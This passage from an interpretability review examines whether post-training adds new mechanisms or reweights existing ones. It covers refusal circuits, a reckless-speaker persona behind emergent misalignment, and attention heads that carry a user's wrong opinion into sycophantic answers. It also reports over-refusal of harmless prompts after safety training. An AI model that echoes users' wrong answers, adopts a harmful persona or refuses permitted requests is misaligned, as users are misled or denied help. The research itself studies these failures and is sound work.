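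The circuits also seemed to drift during safety training. Yu, Huang and colleagues repeated the search at successive checkpoints, each time starting from the previous circuit, and the overlap between consecutive circuits fell from 98% to 78%. They did not repeat the search in the same way on an unchanged model, so part of this drift may come from the search itself.

### Training only the refusal circuit

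To test whether the circuits matter for alignment, Yu, Huang and colleagues restricted safety training to them. They used LoRA but set the update to zero in every row outside the circuit, so attention and over 99% of the MLP rows kept their old weights. For comparison, they trained the same number of randomly chosen rows instead. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the models answered after SFT. The figures for the two restricted versions are averages of four runs.

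| Model | Before | Random rows | Circuit rows | Unrestricted LoRA (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 50.3% | 20.3% | 5.5% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.0% | 19.8% | 11.3% | 0.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 39.6% | 12.6% | 5.4% | 0.6% |

Safety training works better on the circuit than on a random set of rows, which suggests that training can build on refusal machinery already in the model. The Mistral model had already been through instruction training, so its results are not evidence about base models. Still, training a random 1% of the rows achieved roughly 60% to 80% of the same improvement, which should not have happened if refusal needed one particular mechanism.

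Restricted training had fewer side effects. Llama-3-8B wrongly refused 0.8% of harmless prompts before training, 18.8% after unrestricted LoRA and 1.6% after training only the circuit. After training random rows instead, it wrongly refused 2.8%, so most of the benefit came from training fewer weights rather than from choosing the right ones. But training the circuit also did less to stop the model from complying with harmful requests worded to resemble harmless ones. It complied with 62.0% of them, compared with 64.5% before training and 50.5% after unrestricted LoRA.

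### A character that was already there

The other half of the added-mechanism view concerns the character the model adopts. A model trained on bad advice in one field can also start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* examined whether such training builds a new bad character or uses one the model can already represent.

It began with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before the bad training. The model read identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one cautious, so the difference in its residual stream reflected how it represents the speaker rather than the content. The four strongest directions of this difference were similar across medicine, finance, sport and programming. The average overlap between fields was 0.513, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces.

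The study then trained the model on bad advice while removing these directions from its activations at every step. Broadly harmful answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions left them at 27.5%. A separate test indicated that these directions are also enough to produce the behaviour without training. The training therefore seems to work through a representation of the speaker that the model already had.

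However, the intervention also eliminated the bad advice that the model was supposed to learn in the original field, so it may just have stopped the model from playing any bad character. All the measurements come from one model.

The result was very different in the weight delta, where restricting the same subspace had almost no effect. When the weights could not change their output along these directions, 26.6% of answers were broadly harmful, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. These runs trained fewer kinds of matrix than the activation experiment, so their rates can be fairly compared only with each other. In finished models, the part of the delta along the persona directions made up about 0.3% of the whole, and subtracting it did not reliably reduce the misalignment.

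A weight delta can activate a direction without writing to it. Suppose a neuron in a late layer already writes along the "reckless speaker" direction. If training changes earlier layers so that they activate this neuron more, it writes more strongly, although its own weights stay the same. The delta then contains nothing along that direction. This is close to pure reweighting, and it is a reason not to expect a character to have its own visible part of the delta, even if it has its own directions in the activations.

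### Where does the assistant come from?

The persona study started from an instruct model, so it leaves open whether pretraining or post-training created the subspace. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found directions for character traits in the earliest pretraining checkpoints available. Directions taken from a base checkpoint could still shift the behaviour of the finished post-trained models, although each stage of post-training changed how strongly the traits showed. One exception was the "evil" trait in the instruct version of Apertus, where directions from before the 13-trillion-token mark had almost no effect, so a trait's representation can change after it first forms.

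The assistant's character seems to have a similar history. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) extracted the direction associated with the default assistant from the instruct versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, then strengthened it in their base models. This shifted the base models' completions of phrases such as "My job is to" towards the voices of helpful people. The researchers suggest that the assistant mainly inherits from human characters in the pretraining data and later acquires other associations, such as being an AI.

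This is evidence against the claim that post-training creates the assistant from scratch, but not against the claim that it adds a new mechanism for selecting the assistant. A base model can represent a helpful person and still need a prompt to write like one, whereas a post-trained model writes that way by default. Post-training could have produced this default by strengthening the base model's existing mechanisms for choosing a speaker or by adding a new one. Steering experiments can't distinguish these possibilities because steering bypasses whatever normally makes the choice.

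## Which computations in the network are new after post-training?

The weight delta can't answer this question alone, because what a layer does depends on its input as well as its weights. Suppose a late matrix W receives the vector x in the base model. In the post-trained model it receives x + Δx, because training has also changed the earlier layers. Its output then changes by

(W + ΔW)(x + Δx) − Wx = ΔW x + W Δx + ΔW Δx.

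The first term comes from applying the new weights to the old input. The second comes from applying the old weights to the new input, and it can be large even if training didn't change this matrix. The third appears only if both the weights and the input have changed. Transplanting a whole delta can't separate these terms because it moves the early and late changes together, so researchers run networks assembled from parts of both models.

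### Early layers from one model, late layers from the other

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, splits each network in two at about 60% of its depth. The base and post-trained models start from the same prompt and add their most likely tokens until they first disagree. At that point, Zhou subtracts the logit (the model's raw score for a token) of the base model's preferred token from the logit of the post-trained model's preferred token. This difference, Y, is the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities.

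Let U stand for the vectors that reach the cut and L for the layers above it, with B for the base model and D for its post-trained descendant. Zhou measures Y for all four combinations and computes

Δ_B = Y(U_B, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_B)

Δ_D = Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B)

C = Δ_D − Δ_B.

Δ_B is the effect of swapping in the post-trained late layers when the early layers come from the base model, and Δ_D is the effect of the same swap when the early layers are post-trained. The interaction C is the difference between Δ_B and Δ_D. In a linear network with a single late matrix, C would come entirely from the term ΔW Δx.

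Zhou tested five pairs of base and instruct models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. On average, the new late layers added 0.759 logits in favour of the instruct model's token when given the base model's vectors, and 2.439 when given their own model's, so C = 2.439 − 0.759 = 1.680. These increases multiply the token's odds by about 2.1 and 11.5. Measured in logits, the late layers have less than a third of their effect without the early layers they were trained with.

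The interaction was positive in all five pairs and at every cut Zhou tried. Fitting a rotation to align the two models' vectors made almost no difference, so a simple change of coordinates doesn't explain the interaction. The interaction was smaller later in the text, where C at randomly chosen disagreements was 56% as large as at the first disagreement.

The most likely token changed about equally often on base vectors (48.6% of the time) and instruct vectors (52.9%). But the instruct model's choice became the most likely token in only 22.3% of cases on base vectors, compared with 51.3% on instruct vectors. So more than half of the changes on base vectors led to a token that the instruct model would not have chosen.

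These results are evidence against a self-contained instruction-following mechanism in the late layers, but a positive interaction can arise without any new mechanism. Suppose the base model's early layers send a signal of strength 1 and its late layers pass it on unchanged. If post-training doubles the signal the early layers send and makes the late layers double whatever they receive, the four scores are 1, 2, 2 and 4. Then Δ_B = 1, Δ_D = 2 and C = 1, even though training has only amplified an existing signal.

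### A late change that works on the base model

Zhou also compared seven models that different developers had trained from Llama-3.1-8B, using the same 1,400 prompts and the same cut.

| Descendant of Llama-3.1-8B | Interaction C (logits) |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 (mathematics) | −0.54 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 1.39 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 1.57 |
| Hermes 3 | 1.65 |
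| Tülu 3 after DPO | 1.73 |
| Tülu 3 after RL | 2.20 |

OpenMath2 is the exception. On mathematics prompts, its late layers added 3.43 logits when given vectors from the base model's earlier layers and 3.28 when given vectors from its own. This large learned effect hardly depends on how training changed the earlier layers, so it is the closest thing in the study to a separable part, though that part may not be new. Zhou suggests that the base model's early layers may already supply good candidates for the next step of a solution, and that training made the late layers better at selecting among them.

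The interaction in Tülu 3 grew most between the SFT and DPO checkpoints, even though preference training usually changes the weights far less than SFT does. But each checkpoint disagrees with the base model at different tokens, so the increase doesn't isolate what DPO added. Further pretraining on code or biomedical text produced almost no interaction on these prompts, so extra training doesn't necessarily create one.

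### The same answers from different computations

Released models differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of these differences, so Zhou ran a controlled experiment. Zhou trained two LoRA versions of a base model to give identical answers in four formats: plain text, JSON, XML, and text with its characters reversed. Prompts for one version requested the format in ordinary English, while prompts for the other used a fixed meaningless code for each format, such as "DAX". Both versions used the requested format at least 99.8% of the time.

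| Base model | Run | C, ordinary request | C, meaningless code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 0.83 | 3.88 | 3.05 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2 | 0.37 | 9.87 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | 1.58 | 5.71 | 4.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | −4.55 | −2.45 | 2.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | −6.22 | −2.50 | 3.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | −3.82 | 2.91 | 6.73 |

The base model can't have learned what "DAX" means, so at least the link from the code to the format is new. Learning this link made the late layers more dependent on the new early layers in all six comparisons. The adapters in the two versions had similar norms (9.2 to 9.7 in Qwen and 10.7 to 10.8 in Llama). Two deltas can therefore be nearly the same size and produce the same answers, even when their late layers depend on the new early layers to quite different degrees.

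The absolute values are harder to interpret. Most of Llama's interactions are negative, so the late change helped more on the base model's vectors than on the post-trained model's own, possibly because the new early layers had already nearly settled the format and left little for the late ones to add. Qwen's result also depends on the comparison token. With only the correct token's logit, the average difference falls from 5.56 to 2.15, and its confidence interval barely excludes zero.

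### Swapping one neuron at a time

Cutting a network in two locates a computation only coarsely. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) copies much smaller pieces of a post-trained model into its base model and leaves the prompt unchanged. Each piece is either one attention head's share of the query and output matrices or one MLP neuron's share of the gate, up and down matrices.

Judging every patched model by the text it writes would be slow and noisy, so they use an internal signal of instruction following. They run the post-trained model on prompts with an instruction and on the same prompts without it. The average difference between the internal vectors at one chosen layer and position gives a direction v. The score F of any model on a prompt is the similarity of its vector there to v, and the effect of copying a piece c is the average over prompts of

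(F_patched − F_base) / (F_post-trained − F_base).

For example, if F is 0.2 in the base model, 0.7 in the post-trained model and 0.25 after copying one neuron, that neuron restores 10% of the difference. There are far too many neurons to copy one by one, so Sun and colleagues estimate most of these effects by multiplying the gradient of F by each neuron's weight changes.

Sun and colleagues also run a test that copies a component's activation instead of its weights. A component that scores high on activations but low on weights is probably passing on a change made earlier in the network. They compare the two tests and propose that instruction following happens in three steps: components in shallow layers produce the control signal, attention heads in the middle layers collect and route it, and later components turn it into a response. They then use the scores to decide how much each component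 should count when merging several specialised models, and report that this gives the best overall average among the methods they compared.

Part of this account follows from the method's design. Components above the layer where the researchers measure F can't affect it, so the method had to find its sources lower down, though not necessarily in the shallowest layers. Copying one component at a time also misses parts that work only together. This could matter a great deal, since Zong and colleagues found that the two halves of a safety-trained Llama restored far more refusals together than separately. A high score also doesn't show that a neuron's function is new, because strengthening its existing function would raise the score too.

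### Heads that already followed the user's opinion

To show that a computation is new, researchers have to look for it in the base model. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) did this for one form of sycophancy. The study used science questions that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers correctly until the user names a wrong answer, for example by saying "I believe the answer is (B)".

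They ran each question with and without the user's opinion, then copied one attention head's output from the run without the opinion into the run with it. If this restored the correct answer, the head had helped to carry the opinion. Some heads in the first 17 of the 32 layers carry the user's opinion to the last token of the prompt, while others in later layers retrieve whichever answer the model will give, with or without an opinion. Replacing the outputs of four early heads cut the rate of sycophantic answers on these questions from 100% to 13.5%.

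The base model has both groups of heads. The base and instruct models share seven of their ten strongest early heads and nine of their ten strongest late heads. The table gives the average effect of the instruct model's ten strongest heads in each group. An effect of 1 would mean that replacing a single head fully restores the original answer.

| Heads | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
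| Early, carry the opinion | 0.051 | 0.116 |
| Late, retrieve the answer | 0.117 | 0.118 |

Post-training more than doubled the effect of the strongest early heads and left the late ones unchanged. This is good evidence for reweighting, and it fits the refusals that base models produce before any safety training. But the doubling probably overstates the change, because picking the heads that are strongest in the instruct model favours those whose effects happened to grow. Across all early heads, effects in the instruct model rose only 1.33 times as steeply as in the base model.

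The comparison covers one pair of models, and only the instruct model used a chat format. It also doesn't show that training changed these heads' own weights, since earlier layers may instead send them a stronger signal. Weight patching could distinguish between these explanations.

### Facts that the base model represents but doesn't use

Laubrock's work on negated statements seems to be another case of computation inherited from the base model, since simple classifiers could decode the truth from base models that answered badly, though the details are less clear-cut. The first two columns below show how well the models' answers separate true from false statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", measured by d′. Zero is chance, a negative value means the answers rank false statements above true ones, and 4.54 is the maximum. The last two columns show the results for a classifier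 trained only on statements without a negation.

| Model | Answers, base | Answers, after SFT | Classifier, base | Classifier, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | −1.28 | 0.69 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | −1.43 | 3.05 |

Laubrock concludes that the base models had already combined the fact with the negation. But every statement in this set is negated, so a classifier trained on it can succeed by detecting whether the city and the country belong together and learning to reverse the answer. The classifier trained on ordinary statements got the negated ones backwards in both base models, as we would expect if the models represented whether the city and country matched but ignored the "not". SFT may therefore have taught these two models to apply the negation, or at least greatly strengthened a weak ability to do so.

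Laubrock also combined the lower layers of one model with the upper layers of the other. The improvement remained when the first 8 of 32 layers came from the base model and the rest from the SFT model, but it disappeared when the first 16 came from the base model. The weights responsible are therefore mainly in layers 9 to 16.

Copying internal vectors at selected words located the change more precisely and showed a difference between the two models. In OLMo 2, copying the SFT model's vectors for the statement into layer 12 of the base model produced 82% of the improvement, so the base model's upper layers could already use a better representation of the statement. In Apertus, the same kind of copy never produced more than 23%, while copying the vectors for the words after the statement produced 96% at layer 10. Post-training thus mainly changed how Apertus derives an answer from its representation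 of the statement, but in OLMo 2 it also changed the representation.

Post-training can also make the readout worse. When Laubrock asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether a German text was written by a person or an AI, post-training lowered the sensitivity (d′) of their answers by 0.34 on average. Classifiers trained on the internal vectors still separated the texts well, but so did classifiers that only counted words, so the models need not have had any concept of AI authorship.

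A small amount of training could change which of these cues the answers followed. Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 judgments of news articles. With correct labels, d′ reached 4.28 on new articles from the same source and 2.18 on segments from another newspaper, while with random labels it stayed near zero on both. But on short chat messages, the model trained with correct labels did worse than chance (−0.58), because the features that mark AI writing in news tend to mark human writing in chats. The training seems to have connected existing features to the answer rather than taught the model what AI writing is.

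### Does SFT rewrite and preference training reweight?

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, propose a general way to separate the two kinds of change. For a given behaviour, they first select a few dozen MLP neurons whose activity predicts it. The main directions in which these neurons vary together form a small subspace, U. They then approximate the probability of the behaviour as

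p ≈ σ(β · (z + τ)), with z = Uᵀφ,

where φ is the activity of the selected neurons, z is its position within the subspace, β sets how strongly that position affects the behaviour, τ is a threshold, and σ turns the result into a probability. Training *rewrites* the behaviour if it moves the subspace U. It *reweights* the behaviour if U stays in place while z, β or τ changes, so that the model enters the same states more often or responds to them more strongly.

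To measure how far U has moved, they compute

S = ‖U_beforeᵀ U_after‖² / r,

where r is the number of directions. S is 1 if the two subspaces are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. A second measure, retention, compares how well the old and new subspaces separate examples with the behaviour from examples without it in the trained model. A retention of 1 means that the old subspace works as well as the new one.

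Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to show more or less of two behaviours, sycophancy and getting stuck in repetition.

| Trained behaviour | Overlap S, SFT | Overlap S, DPO | Retention, SFT | Retention, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More repetition | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 1.10 |
| Less repetition | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 1.05 |
| More sycophancy | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Less sycophancy | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

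The average overlap is 0.745 after SFT and 0.939 after DPO. Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT tends to rewrite a behaviour's geometry, while reward optimisation mainly reweights it. Their reward-optimisation method was DPO, so these runs provide no direct evidence about RL, although RL's small, spectrum-preserving updates would be consistent with this pattern.

The SFT results only partly support the term "rewriting". The subspace moved, but the old one still separated the examples 81% to 97% as well as the new one, so most of the inherited structure remained useful. The evidence for reweighting is also indirect. DPO left the subspace nearly in place, but the measured changes in how often the model entered it and how strongly it affected the output varied with the condition and the measurement method.

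The comparison uses only activations, two behaviours and one base model. SFT usually changes the weights much more than DPO does, so the difference in overlap may reflect the size of the change rather than its kind. One way to test this would be to stop an SFT run when it has changed the weights as much as the DPO run did.

### How different are two runs of the same training?

A change in activations means little unless it is larger than the difference between two runs of the same recipe. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured both the change and the difference between runs in Qwen3-1.7B in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal vectors into thousands of separate features, and recorded the 10,000 strongest links between features that are active together in two layers. They defined the distance between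 two models as the share of links recorded in either model that appear in only one.

| Training | Distance from base model | Distance between runs |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.057–0.061 | 0.034–0.038 |
| DPO, same number of steps | 0.032–0.036 | 0.030–0.033 |
| RL (GRPO) | 0.034–0.039 | 0.035–0.039 |

Two SFT runs that differ only in their random seed are more than half as far apart as each is from the base model. The changes from SFT are still clearly distinguishable from this seed variation, and Chen, Le and colleagues found the same in Llama-3.1-8B. The changes from DPO are borderline, and those from RL are not distinguishable, even though the RL models had learned their task.

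A few extra runs provide only weak statistical evidence. If the base model were no different from another run of the recipe, it would still be the odd one out with a probability of up to 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of runs. This limit is 20% with four runs, however large the distances are, and reaching 5% takes 19 runs. Chen, Le and colleagues later did 20 SFT runs, and the base model was again the odd one out.

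RL may have had consistent effects even though it wasn't detected. If two runs had each replaced a different set of 100 links, they would differ from each other by twice as much as from the base model. The measured distances were about equal, which suggests that the RL runs shared roughly half of their changes. Those shared changes may not mean much, since links that barely made the top 10,000 would be the first to drop out after any small disturbance.

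Even for SFT, which leaves a clear signature, Chen, Le and colleagues claim a change in structure but not in mechanism. Disrupting the features behind the links that only the SFT model had changed its output far more than disrupting random features did. But the effect of these features, relative to that of the features specific to the base model's links, was smaller in the SFT model than in the base model at two of the three settings tested. The third setting failed a quality check.

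The same caution applies to the other comparisons of activations. An overlap of 0.94 after DPO is hard to interpret without knowing the overlap between two DPO runs. In Zhou's experiment, changing only the seed moved the effect in Qwen from 3.1 to 9.5 logits.

### Can a language model find the difference by reading the weights?

All the methods so far involve running at least one of the networks on text. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) instead gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of two fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 270M, one honest and one sycophantic, and asked it to identify which was which. Claude could do any calculation on the weights but could not run the models. It was right in all six attempts. In the study by Takehi and colleagues that Kundu was replicating, GPT-6 Astra failed in all four attempts.

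The six attempts covered only three pairs of models, so they are not six independent successes. Random guessing would get all three pairs right one time in eight. More importantly, the task was to identify the sycophantic model, not to find the weights that made it sycophantic, so detecting some side effect of the training text could be enough to succeed.

In other tests, Claude was asked what text three small language models had been trained on. It answered "English" all 15 times, although one had been trained on Python code and another on romanised Japanese. Yet it found the main attention head for copying repeated text in every run. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for small image classifiers. The same Claude model recovered real structure from the weights but named CIFAR-10, a familiar set of photographs, as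 the training data even for networks trained on pictures of fast food.

Editing weights to change a behaviour is also an unreliable way to locate it. Qwen3.5-0.8B often loops until it runs out of space, and Takehi and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra raised its MATH-500 score from 7.9% to 48.1% by removing one direction from two MLP layers. In Kundu's replication, Claude raised the score from 6.7% to as much as 58.1% by changing only the output end of the network. It made the model choose tokens more randomly and adjusted the token scores for "Wait" and for the marker that ends the model's reasoning. Neither edit taught the model any mathematics. Because edits in different parts of a network can unlock the same ability, a successful edit doesn't show where training put it.
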